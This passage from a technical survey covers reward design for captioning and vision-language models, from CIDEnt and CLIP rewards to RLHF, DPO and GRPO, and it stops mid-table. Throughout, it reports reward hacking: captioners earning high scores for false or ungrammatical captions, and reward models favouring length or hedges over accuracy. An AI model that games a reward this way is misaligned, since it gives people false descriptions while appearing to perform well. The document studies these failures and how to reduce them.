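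In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) found that some captions their video captioner sampled during training were false but had very high CIDEr scores. For a video of a man and a woman swimming, it produced "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool", which scored 192.5, compared with an average of 44.6 for the likelihood-trained model.

They therefore added an entailment classifier, a network that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. The caption's entailment score, Ent, is the highest such probability over all the references. The reward is

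$$\mathrm{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \mathrm{Ent} < \beta \\ \mathrm{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 0.33$ and $\lambda = 0.45$, roughly the average CIDEr score before reinforcement learning. The whale caption has an entailment score of 0.02, so its reward falls from 1.925 to 1.475.

The penalty is fixed at 0.45, so it changes which caption gets the higher reward only when the false one leads by less than that. The bench caption led by 0.33 (0.87 against 0.54). If the classifier gave it a low entailment score, its reward would drop to 0.42 and training would favour the true caption. The whale caption would still get a higher reward than a correct caption that scored 1.4.

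Pasunuru and Bansal started from a likelihood-trained model and kept part of the likelihood loss during reinforcement learning so that the captions stayed readable. They trained on MSR-VTT, a set of 10,000 videos with 20 reference captions each, and had people compare captions for 250 test samples. People found the CIDEnt model's caption more relevant to the video in 18.4% of cases and the CIDEr model's in 11.6% (p < 0.03). They saw no difference in the other 70%. The CIDEr model had beaten the likelihood-trained one by 21.6% to 13.6%. These gains in relevance are modest, and Pasunuru and Bansal did not measure how much false content the captions contained.

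The entailment check also didn't make up for a poor metric. When Pasunuru and Bansal applied the same correction to BLEU, the BLEU score rose, but people rated the captions below those of the likelihood-trained model.

Checking a caption against references can also penalise a true detail as heavily as an invented one, because a detail that no reference mentions doesn't follow from any of them.

### Rewarding captions that pick out their image

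A captioner can also avoid errors by being vague. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows two photographs of aeroplanes, one taking off from a runway and the other above the clouds. A CIDEr-trained captioner described both as "a large airplane is flying in the sky". Luo and colleagues wanted captions that would let someone tell the two photographs apart.

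They used a retrieval model, which turns images and captions into vectors and measures their similarity $s(I,c)$ as the cosine of the angle between them. The reward for a caption $c$ of image $I$ is

$$r(c) = \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c, I)$$

$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[m + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[m + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

Here $I'$ and $c'$ are the other images and captions in a batch of 128, $m$ is a margin of 0.2, and $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when the caption and its image match each other better than either matches any alternative, by at least the margin. The model was trained on COCO, first for 40 passes through the data with the likelihood loss and then with self-critical training.

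Luo and colleagues tested the captions by showing workers a caption with two similar images and asking which image it described. Five workers judged each of 1,000 pairs.

| Captions | CIDEr | Pairs that at least four of five workers got right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 122.0 | 59.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 126.0 | 56.0 |
| CIDEr and retrieval, λ = 1 | 127.7 | 61.7 |
| CIDEr and retrieval, λ = 10 | 114.3 | 64.6 |
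| Written by people | – | 82.4 |

The retrieval reward made captions more useful for this task, and at the lower weight it also raised CIDEr slightly. Some of the gain on the task probably came from details such as colour. On validation images, the SPICE score for colours fell from 11.8 to 7.2 after CIDEr training, but was 12.9 with the retrieval reward at its higher weight. The higher weight also made the language worse, with one caption beginning "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset".

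Luo and colleagues didn't measure hallucination, and their loss can be zero for a false caption. If the bench caption has a similarity of 0.60 with its own photograph and 0.35 with the closest other photograph in the batch, then $0.2 + 0.35 - 0.60$ is negative, and the image part of the loss is zero even though the caption wrongly mentions a bench. The false word would affect the loss only if the batch held another picture that fitted the caption better, such as one of a woman on the phone who really was sitting on a bench.

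One remedy is to fill the batch with similar pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *Show, Tell and Discriminate* with a closely related reward they called self-retrieval. They ranked uncaptioned images by how closely they matched a reference caption, then sampled from below the top matches. The top matches often fitted the caption too, so it would have been wrong to penalise the captioner for failing to distinguish them from the original image. They also trained on the uncaptioned images, using the retrieval reward alone because CIDEr needs reference captions.

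Later work also judged a caption by whether it identifies its image. *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* (2020), for example, tests this with a set of 5,000 images. A caption with an invented detail can pass this test too, if no other image fits it better.

### CLIP similarity as the whole reward

The retrieval rewards above still relied on CIDEr to keep captions fluent. In *Multi-Modal Reward for Visual Relationships-Based Image Captioning*, Abedi, Karshenas and Adibi (2023) also added image–caption similarity to CIDEr. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried to do without reference captions.

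CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on image–text pairs from the web to give matching pairs similar vectors. Researchers already used its similarity score to grade captions. With $f(I)$ and $g(c)$ for the two vectors, the reward is

$$\mathrm{CLIP\text{-}S}(I,c) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(f(I), g(c)),\, 0\big)$$

Cho and colleagues trained a captioner on COCO for 15 epochs with the likelihood loss and 25 more with self-critical training. They then used each caption as a search query and recorded how often a CLIP model ranked the right image first.

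| Reward | CIDEr | Right image ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 110.3 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 |
| CLIP similarity | 11.2 | 42.5 |
| CIDEr and CLIP similarity | 124.6 | 24.4 |
| CLIP similarity and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 |

Given the reference captions, a CLIP model ranked the right image first only 29.5% of the time, so by this measure the CLIP-trained captions were better than human ones. But this test is close to the reward itself, because it also uses CLIP. The CLIP-trained captions were barely English, and one, for a photograph of planes at an airport, ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP's training hadn't required it to distinguish a sentence from a list of relevant words, so the captioner learned to score well with text like this.

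Cho and colleagues fixed the grammar by training CLIP's text network to detect ungrammatical captions, which they made by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in the references. A small added network outputs the probability $h(c)$ that a caption is grammatical, and the reward becomes $2 \times \mathrm{CLIP\text{-}S} + h(c)$. For the airport photograph, the captioner trained with this reward produced "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

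Ten annotators compared captions for 50 images and preferred the repaired model to the CIDEr-trained one by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to the likelihood-trained one by 49.0% to 41.8%, but that lead could be chance even if all 500 judgements were independent.

None of this shows that the captions were more accurate. Cho and colleagues' new benchmark, FineCapEval, measures how many of the words people used to describe the background, objects and relations also appear in the model's caption. The repaired model's captions included 21.8% of the background words, against 13.1% for the CIDEr-trained model's. That is a gain in detail, but this measure doesn't penalise a caption for adding something false.

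### Why similarity is a weak check on one false word

CLIP encodes a whole caption as one vector and compares it with one vector for the whole image. Every word, true or false, affects the caption's vector, and the reward is a single number for the whole caption, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a false word.

A simplified calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the woman on the phone is sitting, but not on a bench, and that a caption's vector is the sum of one unit vector per detail, all at right angles to each other. Let the cosines with the image vector be 0.20 for the woman, 0.20 for the phone, 0.15 for sitting and 0.05 for the bench. These numbers are made up, but the bench's is above zero because pictures of people sitting outdoors often include a bench. The similarity between the image and a caption with $n$ details is then the sum of the details' cosines divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

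| Details in the caption | Similarity | Reward (× 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| woman, phone | 0.40 / √2 = 0.283 | 0.71 |
| woman, phone, sitting | 0.55 / √3 = 0.318 | 0.79 |
| woman, phone, sitting, bench | 0.60 / √4 = 0.300 | 0.75 |

Mentioning the bench lowers the reward from 0.79 to 0.75. But the caption with the bench still scores higher than the plain true caption, because "sitting" raises the reward by more than "bench" lowers it. If the plain caption is the greedy one, self-critical training will reinforce every word of the caption with the bench, including "bench". CIDEr allowed the same trade-off, but it measured similarity to the references instead of the picture.

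CLIP doesn't add up details this neatly, but there is evidence that the weakness is real. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that CLIP tends to give high similarity scores to slightly altered captions that contradict the image.

### MOCHa: separate terms for fidelity and adequacy

Ben-Kish and colleagues went back to comparing captions with references, but used one term for whether the caption is accurate and another for whether it is detailed enough. Their method, MOCHa, uses the reward

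$$r(c) = \alpha\, r_f(c) + (1-\alpha)\, r_a(c) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid I)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid I)}$$

The fidelity term is $r_f = 1 - 2q$, where $q$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the caption contradicts a reference, averaged over the references. The adequacy term $r_a$ is BERTScore, which compares the caption with the references using a language model's word vectors, so paraphrases can match. The last term is the KL penalty.

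Ben-Kish and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune captioners already trained on COCO, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. They sampled ten captions for each image and subtracted the average reward of the ten from each caption's reward, much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. They also trained one captioner, BLIP-Large, with parts of the method removed.

| BLIP-Large | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
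|---|---|---|---|
| Before MOCHa | 138.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Without the fidelity term | 142.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Without the adequacy term | 132.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Without the KL penalty | 98.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Full reward, self-critical training instead of PPO | 127.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The first three trained versions differ only in the reward, a comparison that the CIDEr experiments lacked. Rewarding adequacy alone raised CHAIRs from 3.5% to 4.4%, while rewarding fidelity alone lowered it to 2.3%. With 5,000 test images, the 2.1-point gap is far too large to be chance. So reinforcement learning can increase or reduce hallucination, depending on the reward.

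Length explains part of the difference, because a longer caption has more chances to include a false object. Captions averaged 20.4 words with adequacy alone, 12.8 with equal weights and 9.7 with fidelity alone. Length doesn't so easily explain the change in CHAIRi, which is the share of mentioned objects that are false.

The fidelity reward led to a different failure, captions that describe almost nothing in the image. For a photograph of a vintage car in a field, the model trained without the adequacy term produced "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties". The model trained without the KL penalty described a painting of oranges, a pitcher and a candle as "a painting of some items". Neither caption mentions an absent object, so both score well on CHAIR.

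The full reward avoided this, but its effect was small. CHAIRs fell from 3.5% to 3.1%, a difference of about 20 captions in 5,000, which could be chance for a single model. But all four captioners improved on both forms of CHAIR, with CIDEr steady or slightly higher, which is more convincing.

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, so Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR, which covers about 2,400. A language model writes captions, an image generator draws them, and the captioner being tested describes the resulting images. Another language model then checks whether each object the captioner mentions belongs to the original caption. MOCHa lowered the hallucination rate on this test by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, from starting rates of 17% to 25%. Those rates are probably too high, because in a manual check of four captioners, 167 of the 364 objects that OpenCHAIR marked as absent were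 in the picture. The generator had drawn things the original caption didn't mention.

MOCHa's fidelity term can also miss false details that the entailment reward would penalise, because it tests whether a caption contradicts the references, not whether they entail it. If the references mention a woman and a phone but not where she is, a caption that wrongly puts her on a bench contradicts none of them. The contradiction test is less likely to penalise true details that the references leave out, but neither test uses the image.

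### Retrieval and image–text matching in 2026

Researchers now apply these rewards to large vision-language models. *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them under ordinary GRPO. One is CLIP similarity, and another, SC, checks captions for keywords that annotators chose for the image. The third, CIM, uses the caption to search a collection of images and rewards the similarity of what it finds to the original. The scores below are F1 for objects on 500 COCO images with detailed reference captions.

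| Model | Before | CLIP | SC | CIM | Re3Cap with CIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.5 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4 | 68.3 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.8 |

CLIP similarity was the weakest reward for all three models, and training with it slightly lowered object F1 for two of them. It did better on attributes, raising F1 from 48.7 to 53.4 for Qwen2-VL. Jia and colleagues describe CLIP rewards as highly prone to reward hacking.

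Re3Cap, their own method, changes the captions that get scored and leaves the reward alone. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several captions for an image.
2. The program retrieves the three most similar images, with their descriptions, and the three descriptions most similar to each caption.
3. It compares the two sets. Content that recurs only in the descriptions retrieved by caption counts as a possible hallucination, and content that recurs only in those retrieved by image counts as a possible omission.
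4. The model rewrites its caption using these notes, and the reward scores the new version. Training then teaches the model to produce such captions from the image alone.

With CIM as the reward, this raised accuracy on questions about relations from 25.0% to 34.9% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 44.2% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. However, the notes describe similar pictures rather than the picture itself. If the three nearest photographs all showed women on benches, the notes could include a suggestion to add a bench that wasn't there.

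The main results don't separate hallucinations from omissions, and F1 can rise while hallucination gets worse. If an image contains ten objects, a caption that names five of them and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A caption that names eight of them and two absent objects has an F1 of 0.80, although a fifth of the objects it names are hallucinated. The gains in the table could therefore come from fewer false objects, fewer missed ones, or both.

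The same concern applies to newer uses of image embeddings. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) trains a captioner so that its internal representation of an image matches the vector from a frozen image model. This is a training loss, not a reinforcement learning reward, but it also aims to capture finer detail, and the paper notes that asking models for more detail can increase hallucination. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a reward that directly counts the false and missing objects in each caption.

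## From 2023: rewards learned from human preferences

CIDEr and CLIP similarity are fixed formulas, and training exposed flaws in both. Researchers can instead learn the reward from people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the answering model to raise its reward-model score. Developers were already training text-only chatbots with this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 researchers applied it to vision-language models, which by then answered open questions in paragraphs that no set of reference captions could cover. They later applied it to audio captions.

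### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, started from LLaVA, an open model that joins CLIP's image network to a language model. Before any reinforcement learning, they retrained it with more human-annotated data, including 83,000 yes/no questions and 23,000 captions. They called the result LLaVA-SFT+.

They then collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. LLaVA-SFT+ produced the answers, and crowdworkers picked the one in each pair with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied.

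The reward model is a copy of LLaVA-SFT+ that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to an input $x$, here an image and a question. If the rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the estimated probability that a rater prefers $y^+$. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31.

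A reward model built from a model that misreads images will misread them too, and in early experiments it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model, but not the model being trained with its rewards, text about the image, either five COCO captions or three annotated explanations of the right answer. If an answer mentions a bench and none of the five captions does, the reward model has some evidence that the answer is wrong.

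The reward also included some fixed terms. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earned 2 points. Long answers lost points, except on questions that needed complex reasoning, where longer answers earned a small bonus. The length penalty was heaviest for detailed descriptions, where an answer of 224 tokens lost 10 points. The model then trained with PPO and a KL penalty on about 72,000 questions.

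To test it, Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4 judged the answers. Its public interface did not accept images at the time, so it worked from a list of objects in the picture and a human-written answer. In a check on two models' answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. The other main test, LLaVA-Bench, measures general answer quality and also uses GPT-4 as the judge.

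| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 81.0 | 1.55 | 76 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 67 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 68 |
| LLaVA 13B | 84.9 | 1.11 | 84 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 55 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 57 |

Reinforcement learning raised both scores at both sizes, so GPT-4 preferred the RLHF models' answers, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall. It rose by one and two points, which amounts to one or two answers out of 96. All of the reduction in hallucination came from the better supervised data.

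The captions and fixed rewards seemed to help. In a comparison of 7B models, ordinary RLHF left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, the same as LLaVA-SFT+, while the full method reached 2.1. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to ordinary RLHF producing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. But the full method also penalises length directly, so the comparison does not show how much the captions contributed.

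### Direct preference optimisation

PPO kept four models in memory here: the model being trained, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the network that learns the baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text models in 2023, needs only the model being trained and the reference model.

It starts from the same goal, a high reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward $r$, the model that best meets this goal is

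$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So a model's own probabilities imply a reward. Put this into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $p^*$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both answers are to the same question:

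$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a rater prefers "A woman is talking on a cell phone" to the caption with the bench. At the start the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the true caption and halves that of the false one, the difference is 0.69 with $\beta = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.41.

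DPO is a sequence-level objective because the preference applies to whole answers. Write $\Delta$ for the difference inside $\sigma$. One training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

As with the policy gradient, every word of an answer gets the same weight, but here the answers come from a fixed dataset. The weight is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. Both captions open with "A woman", so its two contributions cancel. But the update pushes down "phone" in the false caption with the same weight as "bench".

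*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the DPO loss requires no new outputs from the model. This saves compute, but the model may train on mistakes that it no longer makes or that only another model made.

### Marking the false words

A preference between whole answers can reward a hallucination. Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers an example with two descriptions of a crowded street. One includes vehicles that aren't in the image, and the other includes a man holding an umbrella who isn't there either. The sample label marks the second as having fewer hallucinations, so training on this pair would make the model more likely to mention the man with the umbrella.

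Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct the false parts instead. They took about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model. The answers averaged 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections each, most often to objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%). The corrected answer is the preferred one and the original is the rejected one. Their version of DPO also gives the changed words more weight, replacing the log-probability of an answer with

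$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $\gamma = 5$ and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Human annotators then looked for hallucinations in the models' answers to 146 questions, 96 of them from MMHal-Bench.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination, all 146 questions (%) | MMHal-Bench questions only (%) |
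|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human-written short answers | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| The same, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| The same, then corrections with extra weight | 55.5 | 52.1 |

Half of the improvement on the full set came from ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a collection of short questions and answers about images. Most of the rest came from the corrections. The extra weight added two points, or three answers out of 146, which could easily be due to chance.

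Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' whole-answer comparisons. Training on only 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. But the corrected answers were Muffin's own, while the comparisons used another model's answers, so the difference in how much data was needed may partly reflect which model's mistakes the data contained.

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had annotators label fragments without correcting them. They collected 16,000 descriptions from InstructBLIP, another open model, and annotators marked each fragment as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, meaning interpretation that the picture cannot settle. There are no pairs. For a fragment $s$ that follows the text $h$, the loss is

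$$-\log \sigma\left(\pm \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid x, h)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, h)}\right)$$

with a plus for accurate fragments and a minus for inaccurate ones. On 50 new images, this raised the share of accurate words, leaving out analysis, from 71% to 83%. When Gunjal and colleagues also treated analysis as bad, the gain disappeared (70%). They suspect that this is because InstructBLIP tends to end with a sentence of analysis. A model that learns to avoid that sentence keeps describing the picture after it has run out of true things to mention.

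They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training. They did not train a model with one label per description, so their result shows that fragment labels work, but not that they work better than whole-description labels. The two experiments are good evidence for asking people about specific errors, but weak evidence that the training update itself has to single out the false words.

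### Replacing the raters with models

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, used a model in place of the human raters. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times with the same settings, so that the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into single claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
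3. An open vision-language model answers these questions from the image. Each claim for which "no" is more probable than "yes" costs the answer a point.
4. The program pairs higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and drops some pairs, so that the two groups differ in average length by less than a word. DPO then trains on the pairs.

The team ran four rounds of this, with 4,000 questions in each. They also compared the method with simpler ways of judging by training LLaVA 1.5 7B. The last column comes from Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for objects that aren't in the image, much as CHAIR does.

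| Source of preferences | Pairs that people agreed with (%) | Descriptions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.5 |
| Open model scores whole answers | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4V scores whole answers | 92.3 | 37.9 |
| Open model checks each claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |

An open model was nearly useless as a rater when it scored whole answers, but it did better than GPT-4V when it checked one claim at a time. The DPO update still gave every word in an answer the same weight. For this kind of training, judging claims separately therefore seems to matter more than treating them separately in the update. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also used model-written labels, one per sentence, and gave more weight to serious hallucinations.

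After four rounds, the share of descriptions with an absent object had fallen to 10.5%. Human annotators, who looked for every kind of hallucination, found a smaller improvement, from 67.1% of answers to 44.5%. In a second experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, judged its own claims, and the share of its answers in which annotators found hallucinations fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

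Training on RLAIF-V's model-judged pairs also reduced hallucination more than training on human corrections. On the same questions, LLaVA 1.5 named absent objects in 28.5% of descriptions after training on the human-corrected RLHF-V data, against 10.1% with the model-judged pairs. People had corrected answers from other models, which made different mistakes. When the team kept the RLAIF-V method but used the human-corrected text as the preferred answers, the rate was 25.7%. The team suspects that the model learned surface differences in style between the human text and its own.

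### Length, hedging and other shortcuts

Critics of learned preferences commonly object that raters, and the reward models that imitate them, favour long and confident answers. An answer about a picture can contain a dozen claims, and more detail looks more helpful if nobody checks it. For a photograph of an airport with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and its baggage claim area. Sun and colleagues present the second answer as more helpful, but the slogan is not enough to identify which of Houston's airports is shown.

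There is good evidence that judges prefer longer answers, but less agreement on whether the preference is stronger in people or models. In text-only tests, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found a slight bias towards length in both people and models, and it was slightly stronger in people. With images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that model judges tend to prefer longer answers over concise correct ones.

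*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias in three preference datasets for vision and trained reward models on each, with and without the images.

| Dataset | Preferred answer is longer (%) | Reward model accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V ratings) | 59.8 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 67.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
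| POVID (errors inserted into good answers) | 31.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

In this version of the blank-image test, text-only reward models did almost as well as ordinary ones. Length explains only part of this, because the text-only models still did nearly as well when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs for length. The shortcuts did not carry over to other data. Average accuracy for the ordinary reward models fell from 91.4% on the dataset they had trained on to 68.1% on the other two. DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *mDPO* (2024) found that DPO performed similarly with all the images removed from the preference data. A model can therefore learn which objects are risky to mention without getting better at checking whether they are in the image.

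The evidence does not support the objection's claim about confidence, at least for GPT-4V. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared answers of similar length in VLFeedback and found 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" and "suggests", in the preferred ones, though this is still a preference for style over content.

Defenders of preference training argue that better labels reduce these biases, which the results above support only in part. In their view, captions give the reward model something to compare answers with, and corrections tie the preference to particular errors. But Sun and colleagues needed an explicit length penalty as well as captions, and the corrected answers in RLHF-V are longer than the originals in two thirds of pairs. Matching the lengths, as in RLAIF-V, addresses length bias more directly.

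It also guards against the opposite bias, towards short descriptions. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one way of making preference pairs produced preferred descriptions about half as long as the rejected ones, and training on those descriptions alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%.

But captions of the same length can still leave more out. According to *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), the RLAIF-V model writes slightly longer captions than its base model (93.4 words against 89.7) but names fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). Some of the missing objects were presumably hallucinations, but the paper finds that preference-trained models also mention fewer of the objects that are there. For three of the models, making captions longer recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of the lost recall on CHAIR.

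### Preference training and online reinforcement learning in 2026

Online methods such as GRPO train on the model's current outputs, so they should catch mistakes that a fixed set of preferences misses. In a text-only comparison from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, GPT-4 preferred a PPO-trained model's answers to a DPO-trained model's by 42 to 30, with 28 ties. The results on hallucination so far favour DPO over plain GRPO. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) found that GRPO did worse on hallucination tests than the paper's own DPO-based method, although competitive on visual mathematics. The GRPO reward in that paper was accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions, which gives no direct feedback on descriptions.

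Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Beyond Saying Less*, always starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored captions by the harmonic mean of 1 − CHAIRi and object recall (which they call coverage).

| Training | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
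| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 |

DPO improved captions slightly but lost 12 points on the yes/no questions. GRPO made the caption score worse because the model learned to say less, and its detailed descriptions fell from 42 facts on average to 32. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is confounded by their different labels. DPO's came from a model that judged the answers, while the online methods' came from a table of which objects are present and absent in each of 5,000 training images.

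SCAPO, Long and colleagues' own method, uses the same table as GRPO but scores each part of a sentence separately. A part that names an absent object gets −1, a part that names a new real object and no absent ones gets 1, and a part that names no objects gets −0.1. Each score applies only to the words in that part. If the program split the bench caption before "while", SCAPO would reward "A woman talking on a cell phone" and penalise "while sitting on a bench".

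Long and colleagues provide better evidence than RLHF-V that one score per response can be too coarse. When they gave whole responses a single score based on the hallucination rate, that rate fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply. When they used the caption score instead, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate rose too, to 17%.

Even so, SCAPO mostly makes captions more complete. On COCO, CHAIRi fell only from 15.1% to 13.4%, while coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7%. If coverage had risen that much with no change in hallucination, the caption score would have been 78.9, so nearly nine tenths of the gain came from naming more real objects. On AMBER, hallucination barely changed (4.9% to 4.8%). Most of the gain in yes/no accuracy came from having the model describe the image before answering, which alone raised the untrained model's accuracy to 86.9%.

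## From 2025: rewarding the correct answer in visual question answering

A learned reward depends on what human raters or judging models detect, and both can score a longer answer above a more accurate one. When a question has a known answer, developers can instead base the reward on whether the model's final answer matches an answer key. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that learned to reason largely from rewards of this kind on mathematics and programming problems. By March, researchers were training vision-language models in the same way.

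### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe with images

*Visual-RFT* (2025) was an early example and used GRPO. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, write out the usual steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags.
2. The model writes several responses to the same question and image (eight in their experiments).
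3. A program gives a response 1 point if the final answer matches the key and another 0.5 if the tags are in place.
4. GRPO compares each response's points with the group's average and updates the model.

The points for tags soon stop affecting training. Once every response in a group has the tags, the points raise all the rewards equally and cancel when GRPO subtracts the average, leaving correctness as the only training signal.

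This limits which questions developers can use. Xiao and colleagues started with about 500,000 questions and kept the 180,000 whose answers a program could check, such as a number, a single word or a multiple-choice letter. They then dropped questions that the model always or never got right, which left 18,000. The second filter mattered a good deal, because without it plain GRPO scored 67.2% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, slightly below the 68.2% the model scored before this training. A paragraph describing a photograph has no single right answer, so a model trained this way gets no direct feedback on its descriptions.

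Some teams apply reinforcement learning directly to an existing model. MM-R1, for instance, was trained this way on 6,000 questions. Others first fine-tune the model on worked solutions from a stronger one. R1-OneVision was fine-tuned on 155,000 such solutions before reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose again that the woman on the phone is sitting, but not on a bench. The model is asked whether she is sitting or standing, and it writes five responses (all invented for this example).

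| Response | Description true? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her knees are bent, so she is sitting | yes | 1 | 0.82 |
| Her bag is on her lap, so she is sitting | yes | 1 | 0.82 |
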